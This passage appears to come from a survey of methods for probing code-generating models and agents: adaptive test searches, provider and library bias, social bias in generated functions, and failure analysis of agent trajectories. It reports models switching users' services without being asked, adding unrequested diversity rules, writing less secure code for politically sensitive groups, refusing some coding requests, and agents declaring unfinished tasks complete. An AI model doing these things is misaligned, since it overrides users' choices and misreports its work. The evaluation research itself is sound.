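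On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's error rate was 90%, almost twice AutoDetect's 46%, but the comparison isn't quite even. ProbeLLM started from questions that the model had already failed and ran for 100 tests. The version of AutoDetect that the researchers built for the comparison started from randomly chosen benchmark questions and stopped after at most three rounds. As a reference point, the researchers also included PAIR, a method for getting around safety training, which reached 38%.

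The researchers also clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the original benchmarks together. Few clusters contained both kinds, so they conclude that ProbeLLM finds weaknesses the benchmarks miss. However, questions written by a model may also form separate clusters because their style is different.

Four doctoral students and one undergraduate audited the results. They rated 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with every judge-model verdict they reviewed. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they identified the one from the other cluster 93.3% of the time. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, so the perfect agreement with the judge could be based on very few.

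Even a small share of wrong reference answers can account for a large share of a strong model's failures, so a person has to check more of the failures when the model is stronger. For example, if 6.4% of all tests have a wrong reference answer and the target model fails every one of them, those tests make up 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures but 20% of GPT-oss 20B's.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two models on the failures, mixed with questions that the models had answered correctly. The models received a reward whenever GPT-5.2 judged an answer correct. Accuracy improved on a set of difficult questions from ProbeLLM. The gains grew up to about 150 to 200 training examples, then shrank. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

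This is some evidence that training can address the causes of the failures. It is weaker evidence that training repaired the underlying weaknesses, because Micro search produces many close variants of the same question, and the researchers don't describe any step to keep variants of training questions out of the difficult evaluation set. They also trained on failures from all five benchmarks together, four of which are unrelated to code.

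### Graded answers instead of executed programs

ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 compare the programs that target models write for its new questions with reference answers, rather than running them, even though MBPP comes with unit tests. In the documented procedure, ProbeLLM sends the question to the target model, passes the reply to the judge model and records the verdict, and no step runs the reply as a program. The Python tool is for the test writer. According to ProbeLLM's *Core Concepts* page, the prompt for a reference answer asks for at most three sentences, which suits a fact or a number much better than a program.

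The 90% error rate therefore can't be compared with a pass rate on MBPP. The human audit might not catch a program that the judge model misread, because the annotators also read the replies and reference answers instead of running the code.

Some of the failures may come from questions that sound like programming but test mental arithmetic. In one example from the paper, the target model had to work through a chain of operations on 32-bit numbers and gave the wrong final value. A model could fail this question and still write a correct short program for the same calculation. The paper doesn't state which benchmark this example started from.

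To search for weaknesses in a code generator, a team can keep the tree and the formula and replace the grading. The test writer would produce a request, a reference program and tests. Software would confirm that the reference program passes the tests, then run the target model's program several times, and E would be the number of failed attempts. This would reduce the number of questions with wrong reference programs but not eliminate them.

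### Searches built for code and coding agents

*Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025) uses a tree search that runs programs. Each node combines programming concepts with a difficulty level, such as hard problems about loops and sorting, so each node is already a slice. The search has three phases. The first rewards success, which moves the search towards harder combinations until the target model's performance begins to drop. The second rewards failed tests, repeated attempts and the need for outside help with repairs. The third generates several new problems for each weak combination, to check whether the model has trouble with the combination in general or only with one problem.

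GPT-4o mini wrote the problems. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o had no failures at the two easiest levels and failed about two thirds of the time at the two hardest. Majdinasab and colleagues single out dynamic programming and data structures as GPT-4o's weak points. But its failure rate at the hardest levels was 66% or 67% for all ten concepts, including loops and conditionals, so these figures show an effect of difficulty but no particular weakness in those two concepts. The rates are probably so similar because hard problems combine several concepts, so one failure counts against each of them.

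The target model also writes its own tests, so it can misread a request the same way in both the program and the tests. Llama 3.1 405B often had the right logic but didn't follow the required output format, and the software rejected those answers immediately. A report on the model's weaknesses would have to separate these cases from programs that give wrong results. A later version, *PrismBench* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2026), tested eight models instead of five.

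Three methods from 2026 apply similar ideas to coding agents, where each test is a whole project instead of one function. *SecProbe* (2026) tests how well agents repair security flaws. It chooses which security skill to test next based on the agent's results so far. If no suitable task exists, it builds one, with a code project, a reference patch and tests that try to exploit the flaw. The initial collection has 353 tasks in six programming languages, covering 151 types from a standard catalog of software flaws. That averages just over two tasks per type, too few to show that an agent is weak on a particular type, so it makes sense to build new tasks where failures appear.

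*CODA-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on tasks that involve large amounts of data, and it makes those tasks harder instead of moving to new topics. One model keeps revising a task as long as another model solves it too often. A failure can also mean that the revision broke the task, so the software looks for defects and has them repaired. People then confirm that the task is still solvable before it enters the benchmark. This last check is worth copying because the easiest way to make a task harder is to leave out something the solver needs.

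In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), one model writes and solves repair tasks that target weaknesses seen in its earlier attempts. The software discards tasks that don't run or can't be solved. It then rewards a task if training on it would change the model in roughly the same direction as training on a separate set of trusted tasks. Because the method is meant to improve the model, it favors tasks that are useful for training over a complete account of its failures.

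### Why a search's error rate is not a failure rate

A search concentrates its tests where failures seem likely, so the error rate it measures depends on how effective the search is as well as on the model. In the time-zone example, the model fails 15% of all tasks but 70% of time-zone tasks. If a search finds this weakness early and uses 80 of its 100 tests on time zones, it will record about 59 failures.

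Reweighting the results by topic would correct only part of this. Within the time-zone tasks, the search also drifts towards the worst cases, such as appointments during the hour skipped when clocks go forward. It returns to branches with many failures, including those where the model failed by chance. Many of the tests are also variants of one another, and fifty rewordings of one question provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than fifty.

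Comparing models has the same problem, since each one gets different questions. In another set of searches that started from MBPP, Huang, Jiang and colleagues recorded an error rate of 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% for GPT-5.2. A gap that large very likely reflects real progress, but it isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 makes a third as many mistakes in practice. Giving both models the questions from GPT-3.5's search would also be unfair, because that search looked for questions GPT-3.5 would get wrong.

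A search can define a slice, but the slice's failure rate has to be measured on held-out tasks. The search log should still include every test that the target model passed, because a list of failures alone doesn't show how many tests it took to find them.

### Blind spots of the test writer

A search can only include cases that its test writer generates. If the test writer never generates offsets of forty-five minutes, no formula will lead the search to them. Macro search prompts for a topic unlike the earlier ones, but the same model still generates that topic, with some help from web search.

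Changing the test writer can change the results dramatically. The table shows error rates in searches that started from MBPP.

| Target model | Tests by GPT-5.2 | Tests by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tests by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 20% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 35% | 70% |

GPT-5.2 was also a target in the searches with the other two test writers. It did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude wrote the tests (43% against 20%) and better when Llama wrote them (54% against 71%). The choice of test writer can therefore change which model looks weaker. The method did find many failures with each test writer, which is why Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe it as robust to that choice.

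Llama 3.3 70B is the oldest of the three models that wrote tests, and its tests led to the most failures. It may have written harder questions. It may also have written more wrong reference answers, in which case part of the 71% would be Llama's mistakes rather than Gemini's. We can't tell, because the human audit doesn't give separate figures for each model that wrote tests.

Errors that the test writer shares with the target model are harder to notice because they produce no failures. The results for GPT-5.2 are consistent with this concern. The search found ten clusters of failures when Claude wrote the tests and ten when Llama did, but only five in the comparison of model generations, where GPT-5.2 probably wrote the tests itself. Chance and differences in setup could also account for some of the gap.

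Limits on the tools create further gaps. According to ProbeLLM's documentation, the test writer's Python code has to finish within six seconds in a restricted environment, so the search will tend to exclude questions whose answers depend on a database server or a long simulation, even if the target model is bad at them.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method becomes much less effective once the target model is as good as the model that writes and grades the tests. This limitation applies to anyone testing the strongest available model. Running programs helps because the test writer can then check answers it could not have worked out alone. Building the task around a known solution, as *CODA-BENCH* does, also helps.

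A team can measure some of the search's remaining blind spots by planting a weakness in the target model. For example, it could instruct the model to ignore daylight saving and see whether the search finds the problem without a hint. It should try this with test writers from at least two companies. If none of them finds the planted weakness, then finding no failures in the unmodified model is little evidence that it has none.

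## Finding biases that unit tests do not catch

A function that ranks job applicants can pass all its tests and still deduct points for age. A login page can accept every correct password and still let in anyone who skips the form. It is often hard to tell from a single program whether a model tends to write code like this, so a team has to collect many programs and compare the model's choices with what an unbiased model would have written.

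### Choosing a reference

The comparison needs a reference, the shares that the team would expect without a bias. Suppose the team in the time-zone example asks its code generator 200 times for a program that sends the reminder as a text message. The request names no messaging service, and four services could do the job. Of the 200 programs, 120 use service A, 50 use B, 20 use C and 10 use D. The table compares A's 60% share with three references.

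| Reference | A's share in the reference | Tilt towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal choice among the four services | 25% | +35 points |
| Choices of 40 experienced developers (20 picked A) | 50% | +10 points |
| Same request with another first name for the user (116 of 200 programs use A) | 58% | +2 points |

Equal choice requires no computation, but it assumes that the four services are equally good. The developers' choices allow for differences in quality, although with only 40 developers, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Swapping the name requires no judgment about which service is best, only the assumption that a name shouldn't matter. But it can't show overuse, since a model that picks A every time would show no tilt.

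The team should spread its requests over several tasks, since 200 answers to one request show only how the model handles that request. It also needs a rule for scoring programs that use two services. Catal and colleagues, who built the provider benchmark VIBENCH, give each service half a point.

### Libraries and programming languages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) compares models' choices of Python libraries mainly with experts' choices. The researchers gave eight models 525 BigCodeBench tasks whose descriptions don't mention the libraries in the reference solution. Each model wrote three programs per task, and the researchers recorded what the programs imported. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it.

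That number probably overstates the models' habit of importing NumPy. The prompt told them to use an external library, and the count seems to include any task where at least one response imported NumPy. Looser prompts produced similar preferences, though. Twist and colleagues also see a lack of diversity in the 32 to 39 libraries that each model used, but the reference solutions for the same tasks use only 34.

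Twist and colleagues used growth in GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) to look for newer libraries that models neglect. When asked for the initial code for a web server, the models on average used Flask in 88% of responses and the faster-growing FastAPI in 9%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask. The researchers acknowledge that stars are an imperfect measure, and a library can gain them quickly without being the better choice.

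To study the choice of programming language, the researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. They had each model write initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust. They then asked each model to rank the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

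The mismatch is more convincing evidence than the library counts because it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of Python. A team can also test for it easily. The models' choice may be defensible, since the prompt asked only for initial code, and a developer might sensibly sketch a project in Python before rewriting it in a faster language.

All eight models are old. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries, so the bias may be weaker there.

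### Code that changes to another company's service

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, measured preferences between providers, meaning the companies or projects behind a service. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses, such as speech recognition and sending email, and gave them to seven models. For requests without existing code, they summarized each model's choices with the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the numbers of times the model used each of n providers, from smallest to largest, the index is

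$$\text{Gini} = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + n\,x_n}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The index is 0 when the model uses all providers equally and near 1 when it uses one provider out of many almost exclusively. The messaging example, with counts of 10, 20, 50 and 120, gives 1.70 − 1.25 = 0.45. The index also depends on how many providers the team counts. Adding a fifth service that the model never used raises it to 0.56, even though the model's programs are the same.

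The median index in the study was 0.80. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-V2.5, which used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. To compare the largest companies more fairly, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the 15 uses that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support. For these uses, most models were biased towards Amazon, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B were biased towards Google.

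Comparing the models' choices with market share leads to a different conclusion from comparing them with equal shares. Amazon had about 32% of the cloud market and supplied just over 30% of the services in the models' cloud-hosting programs, so its share looks about right. Microsoft had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs. A team that used equal shares might report a bias towards Amazon and miss the larger discrepancy, which is how rarely the models used Microsoft.

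The more serious finding is that models sometimes switched services in code they were given. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition, a paid service. In the full experiment, the researchers asked models to debug code, translate it from Python to Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused lines. The models switched to another provider's service in 11,582 cases, or 2.0% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%.

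Comparing the output with the user's own code makes it much easier to call an unrequested switch a fault. Translation is a partial exception because some Python libraries have no Java version. Switches were most common in translation and debugging, and occurred in only 0.3% of requests to add tests or features. In a small study, 87% of participants didn't notice the switch directly and would have accepted the code.

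The switches are weaker evidence that models favor particular companies. Google was the most common replacement, at 14.9% of switches, but the rest were spread across many providers. Microsoft's services made up 11.5% of those replaced, which suggests a bias against Microsoft only if its share of the original programs was clearly smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent switches by changing the prompt. They tested 200 prompts, chosen to include many that had caused switches before, so the starting rate was high, at about 30%. Telling the model to keep the named service cut the rate to about 10%, but a more general instruction to answer fairly and objectively raised it to about 44%.

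### Whether models favor their own maker

A Google model might use Google's services often just because they are popular. Catal and colleagues therefore use models with no link to any of the tested providers as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, while the three unlinked models used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. The difference of 18.8 points was the largest of any model in the study.

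Amazon's Nova-2 Lite and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead used their own company's services less often than the unlinked models did, by 13.8 and 4.5 points respectively. The Gemini result depends on which models serve as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google in 23.8% of programs, so it would have appeared to favor Google by about five points if compared only with Grok 4.1 Fast, which used it in 18.9%. Three reference models are too few to establish a gap this small.

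The benchmark also has a version for coding agents, in which the agent builds a ten-file project. Four files repeat the tasks from the simpler version, so the results are comparable. The table shows how much more often each model used services linked to its maker than models without that link did. For OpenAI's models, those services include Microsoft's.

| Model | Single programs | Agent projects |
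|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 |

When the researchers repeated the agent test with a different harness, the larger tilts remained, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 8.1 points and Qwen's disappeared. The size of a tilt may therefore depend partly on the harness.

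Four other files in each project covered separate tasks, such as translating text, where the agent could choose another company. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had used Google in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in these later files. Catal and colleagues describe this as a possible path to dependence on one provider. However, the model chose Google most of the time anyway, and the figure isn't compared with results from projects that began with another company. Developers also have good reasons to keep a project with one provider, such as a single account and a single bill.

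Listing the alternatives in the prompt doesn't reliably remove a model's tilt toward its maker's services. For single programs, a list of documented services changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's tilt from +30.9 to −3.5 points, but it made no difference in agent projects. The order of the list can matter as much as the model's maker. Across the four models tested in agent projects, the maker's own service was chosen 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. Shuffling the list for every prompt would keep a fixed order from skewing the results.

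The study measures what the models write, so it can't show why they write it. Catal and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of intent. A company's training data may simply contain more good examples of its own services, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for Google.

### When a preference is a defect

There is a good case for defaulting to a popular library, which tends to have better documentation and more people fixing its bugs. Models were also probably trained on more examples of it, so the code they write with it is more likely to run. Twist and colleagues accept most of this argument. Recommending every provider equally often would also be a strange goal for a product, because a developer who asks for file storage ten times gains nothing from ten different recommendations.

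The opposing argument is that a model's default can end up in millions of projects, while a developer's habit affects only a few. If later models learn from that code, a newer library may never become common enough for them to use it, even if it is better. Many users also don't know there was a choice to make, especially beginners, who are the least able to judge whether the default suits them.

Both arguments are reasonable, so an unequal share alone is best reported as a preference, with the reference stated beside it. Calling it a defect is much easier to justify when the request gives a reason to choose something else. Python's popularity doesn't make it suitable for a trading platform that needs very fast responses, and Google's popularity doesn't justify replacing a service the user already has.

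A model's tendency to choose its maker's own products is harder to classify. The code may work well and be consistent with the request. But the company that sells the model also earns money from the chosen service, and a buyer would reasonably want to know that before relying on the model's choice.

### Functions that use race, sex or age

There is often wide agreement on what counts as bias in decisions about people. For example, two job applicants who differ only in race or sex should get the same result. A test can therefore look for bias without knowing which applicants deserve the job.

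*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) was one of the first studies to measure social bias in generated code. Its prompts included an unfinished function called `find_disgusting_people`, with ethnicity as one of its inputs. Almost no completion of such a function would be fair, so the result mainly shows whether a model complies with a prejudiced request. *Bias Unveiled* (2024) used more ordinary requests and introduced a testing tool called Solar. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used Solar in a larger study.

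Solar gives the model a description of a person, with details such as gender, religion, college major and communication skills. It asks for a function with a neutral name, such as `suitable_for_journalist`. One model wrote a function that accepted anyone who had studied journalism unless they were transgender. To detect this, Solar creates several people who are identical except for gender, runs the function on each one and checks whether the results match. It does the same for other attributes. The details these people share must be chosen carefully. If the function rejects everyone who studied communication, for example, a test that uses only people with that major will miss the gender bias.

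Rabbi and colleagues collected five programs for each of 343 tasks from four models. The share of working programs with at least one such bias ranged from 28.3% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All four models are obsolete, and the prompts may have encouraged bias by listing the sensitive attributes next to the relevant ones. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's rate from 28.5% to 65.2%.

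Age and employment status were among the most common sources of bias, but they are also the attributes most likely to be relevant. A function that decides who can get a driving license has to consider age, and the benchmark lists age as relevant for licenses. A team should write down which attributes the code for each task may use before reading any generated code.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detects bias by reading the program instead of running it. It gives the model a fair scoring function and asks for a similar one for a particular job, college major or medical treatment. Software then looks for conditions on a sensitive attribute that add or subtract points. The software's results matched human readers' judgments 96% of the time. This method can find a biased line that no test input would reach, but only if the software recognizes the way the line is written. Both methods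 can miss a rule that uses a stand-in for a sensitive attribute, such as a postcode that closely tracks race.

*FairCoder* tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models showed less bias on gender and race, which earlier studies had covered, than on age or family background. In college admissions, every model gave more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. The models showed more bias when they wrote test cases for a function, because they had to invent people. For example, they often made a high-risk HIV patient a Black man.

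The benchmark's overall score, FairScore, can make a biased model look good. It combines R, the share of responses that don't use the sensitive attribute, with E, which measures how evenly the other responses treat the groups:

$$\text{FairScore} = R + E - R \times E$$

E is the entropy of the groups' shares of the points, scaled so that equal treatment gives 1. Suppose half of a model's programs ignore gender, and the other half give men three points for every point they give women. Then R is 0.5, E is about 0.81, and FairScore is about 0.91. GPT-4o's actual score for writing functions was 0.86. A reader needs the share of biased programs as well as the combined score.

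A model's output may follow a different standard of fairness from the one researchers test for. For example, the GPT models explicitly gave women extra points for some male-dominated jobs to promote diversity, which fails a test that requires equal treatment. Some employers might want such a rule, but a model that adds it without being asked makes a policy decision for the user.

It is unclear whether reasoning before answering reduces bias. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on *FairCoder* tasks and found that reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. The code's quality score also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59, but the tool that produced this score checks for likely errors and poor style without running the program. When Rabbi and colleagues told models to think step by step and ensure fairness,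 GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias rate rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, and only CodeLlama improved.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and only one of the prompts mentioned fairness. Mentioning fairness may draw a model's attention to attributes it would otherwise ignore, but neither study tested this. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to ChatGPT and Gemini, and adds a measure of how much each protected attribute influences the bias.

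### Irrelevant words and security holes

Security holes are common in generated code, so a team needs to know the normal rate before it can call anything a bias. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites a study in which 9.8% to 42.1% of the code was vulnerable, depending on the model. Ordinary unit tests miss many of these holes because attackers use inputs that the program's author didn't expect.

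CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment on whether irrelevant words change this rate. CrowdStrike is an American security company that sells protection against such risks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, by running the published version directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

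The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and encryption. They left the tasks unchanged and added phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, producing 30,250 programs per model. A judge model rated each program's security from 1 to 5.

Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

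Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than at the normal rate. This is the largest of 120 such differences, so it is probably partly luck. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code with several related terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

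The headline comparison changes two things, because the normal prompt mentions neither Tibet nor industrial control systems. Comparing a control system in Tibet with one in the United States would isolate the effect of the political word. Errors by the judge could also distort the result. The judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of 85 programs that a person had also rated. Errors spread evenly across both prompts would only shrink the gap, but the word "Tibet" in the code might affect the judge's ratings.

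CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that because Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association may then have spread to its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow behavior causes bad behavior in unrelated areas. The experiment doesn't test this explanation or rule out simpler ones, such as a model writing worse code whenever the prompt contains an unusual setting.

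In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing the user has a similar effect. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-oss 120B contest problems along with one of 18 descriptions of a developer's nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a prompt without a description, Gemini's correctness fell by an average of 1.5 points, while GPT-oss's rose with every description, by 3.4 to 5.7 points.

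All 18 descriptions led to an improvement, which suggests that having any description matters more than which group it names. For GPT-oss, the gap between the most and least helpful descriptions was only 2.3 points. Security showed no consistent pattern, but this is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result because contest problems rarely involve passwords, databases or other things an attacker could exploit.

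A team can test its own system prompt in the same way. The test should include harmless phrases of similar length, such as "based in Norway", to measure the effect of adding any words. Before grading, software should remove the place and group names from the generated code so the judge can't tell which prompt produced it.

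## Finding recurring failures in coding-agent sessions

A coding agent may take 75 steps to fix one bug, and the step that ruins the attempt can come long before any test fails. Suppose an agent has to repair a reminder that goes off an hour late. It opens the wrong file at step 10, bases its fix on what it read there, and spends its last 40 steps correcting errors that the fix caused. No one could trace the failure to step 10 from the task description, which mentions only reminders, or from the final result, which shows only that the tests failed.

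*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measures how early such steps come in 47 failed trajectories of 40 to 100 steps each. It finds the decisive step by restarting the agent from earlier points and checking how often it still succeeds. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through. Four agents lost the task within their first five steps. In seven trajectories, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit, so a search for error messages would have found nothing.

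### From a trajectory to a comparison

Methods for grouping single-prompt results need one request and one program per row, so a trajectory has to be broken up first. Most analyses do this in three stages.

1. Software converts each trajectory into a common format, and often a language model summarizes it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) splits trajectories into thoughts, actions (such as running a command) and results.
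2. A person, a set of rules or a language model labels the steps, or software clusters steps that look alike.
3. The analyst compares how often each label occurs in passed and failed runs.

The labels can come from a fixed list, such as the one in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower ones and 120 finer categories. Two researchers tested the list by labeling 20 sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. Agreement between a language model and one of the researchers was 0.74 and 0.71. The sentences came from research papers, which describe behavior more tidily than an agent's own log does.

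*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) compares 701 passed runs with 2,280 failed runs using two measures. The presence rate is the share of runs in which a pattern appears at all, and the step fraction is the share of steps that the pattern takes up. Raw counts would mislead because failed runs outnumber passed ones by more than three to one. A pattern present in 40% of both groups would appear in 912 failed runs and 280 passed ones. The agents in the study operated ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, but the measures suit coding agents too.

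The two measures can give conflicting results, usually because runs differ in length. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of misreading a file at every step, whether or not the run eventually fails. The misreading will appear in 33% of 20-step runs and 78% of 75-step runs. If failed runs are longer, the presence rate will make this harmless slip look like a strong sign of failure, while the step fraction stays at 2% in both groups. But a single disastrous command in a long session barely changes the step fraction, so an analyst needs both measures.

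### How AutoTraceGT builds its own categories

A fixed list includes only behaviors that somebody has already thought of. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, present AutoTraceGT, which builds the list from the trajectories. It automates grounded theory, a method from the 1960s that social scientists use to analyze material such as interviews without choosing categories beforehand.

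The first stage is open coding. A language model reads one trajectory in chunks of 50 messages, carrying a short memo from each chunk to the next. For each episode it records a label of two to five words, the step numbers and a quotation as evidence. The model is prompted to label the kind of behavior rather than the event. If an agent tries something, fails and tries it again, the label should be "persists without adjusting strategy" rather than "retries failed action".

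In axial coding, a model groups the labels from a batch of 30 trajectories into categories and describes how the categories relate. It also notes whether each category occurs in failed runs, successful runs or both. Another model then compares the new categories with the running list, the codebook, and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag each one, with instructions to prefer merging. On trajectories from SWE-agent, an agent that repairs bugs in real projects, a category called "edit application errors" began with 9 supporting examples. By the tenth version, after ten similar proposals were merged into it, it had 84.

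AutoTraceGT stops building the codebook when fewer than 20% of the codebook decisions add a category in two consecutive rounds. Grounded theorists call this point saturation. In the next step, theoretical coding, a model picks one central category and writes an account of why runs fail, using only the codebook and its revision history. With GPT-5 mini, a complete codebook for the SWE-agent data cost $1.91.

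The stopping rule is looser than the word "saturation" implies, because the process can stop while almost a fifth of the decisions are still adding something new. In practice, the share at stopping was usually lower, with a median of 5.6% across 12 SWE-agent runs. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference for merging, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, though its content remained similar. Merging also puts edits to the wrong file in the same category as edits that break the syntax, although an engineer would probably fix the two differently. The saved quotations make it possible to separate them again.

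### Recovering failure modes that people had found

To evaluate the categories, Lu and colleagues compared them with failure modes that experts had identified in the same trajectories. A judge model decided which categories matched. The three benchmarks cover household tasks (ALFWorld), questions that need web research (GAIA), and online shopping (WebShop), and none of them tests programming.

| Benchmark | Human failure modes recovered | Recovered in a single pass | Individual failures explained |
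|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

For the single pass, the same model read as many trajectories as fit into one prompt and wrote a codebook directly. The repeated rounds clearly helped, but the human lists have only 10 to 15 entries, so one match more or less moves a result by 7 to 10 percentage points. The percentages also don't quite fit the lists. No whole number of GAIA's 11 failure modes gives 73.7%, so the calculation must have used some other count. The GAIA figure in the last column shows that a codebook can cover most of the known failure modes and still leave 42% of the individual failures unexplained.

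Two graduate students checked 100 of the judge model's decisions. Both disagreed with it in eight cases, and in seven of these they found a match it had missed, so the recovery rates may be slightly too low.

AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories that matched nothing on the human lists. Both students judged all 17 to be real behaviors and 14 to be related to failure. For each of the other three, at least one student judged the behavior harmless in itself. In one new GAIA category, the agent announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. The human list grouped errors by the part of the agent's thinking that went wrong, such as planning or action, and this error falls between planning and action.

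### Symptoms of difficulty

The evidence on coding comes from 2,000 SWE-agent trajectories, of which only 167 succeeded. Successful agents tended to write a short script that reproduced the bug, trace the bug to specific code, and make a small edit there. Failed agents more often rewrote large sections or ran superficial tests that never triggered the bug. In a statistical model relating the categories to the outcome, "uses sweeping workaround" had one of the strongest links to failure, but the model had 68 predictors for 396 trajectories, so the size of any one link is unreliable.

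An agent may resort to sweeping workarounds because the bug is hard, in which case it would have failed anyway and telling it to stop using them wouldn't help. The next table gives an example with 200 invented runs, where the suspicious pattern is repeatedly editing the same file.

| Tasks | Runs with repeated edits | Passed | Runs without | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
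| Hard | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |

Repeated editing makes no difference to the pass rate on either easy or hard tasks. But it appears in 43 of the 80 failed runs (54%) and only 27 of the 120 passed runs (23%), because agents do it more on hard tasks. An analyst who looked only at the totals would report it as a major cause of failure.

Run length is just as ambiguous. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, all 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit used Grok models and failed. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, passed 26% of the time when it took one step and 50% when it took six or more.

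The easiest way to hold difficulty constant is to run the same agent on each task several times and compare its passes with its failures. This works only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Analysts also have to check when a pattern starts, because one that starts after the decisive step can't have caused the failure. For example, a bad decision at step 10 can cause both a loop at step 50 and the final failure.

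Changing the behavior is a stronger test of whether it causes failure. Aggarwal and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped early and declared an unfinished task complete. They had a separate model review each run when the agent stopped and tell the agent what was still missing. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on their 200 longest tasks rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, or five more tasks. Early stopping therefore probably caused some failures, but preventing it this way raised the pass rate only slightly.

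### Habits of the model, the harness and the settings

Pooling runs from several agents creates a similar problem. If one agent reads far more files than another and also fails more often, reading files will look like a cause of failure. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), the largest comparison so far, shows how much agents' habits can differ. It analyzes 143,209 trajectories from 117 models in 125 configurations, each a model with its harness and settings.

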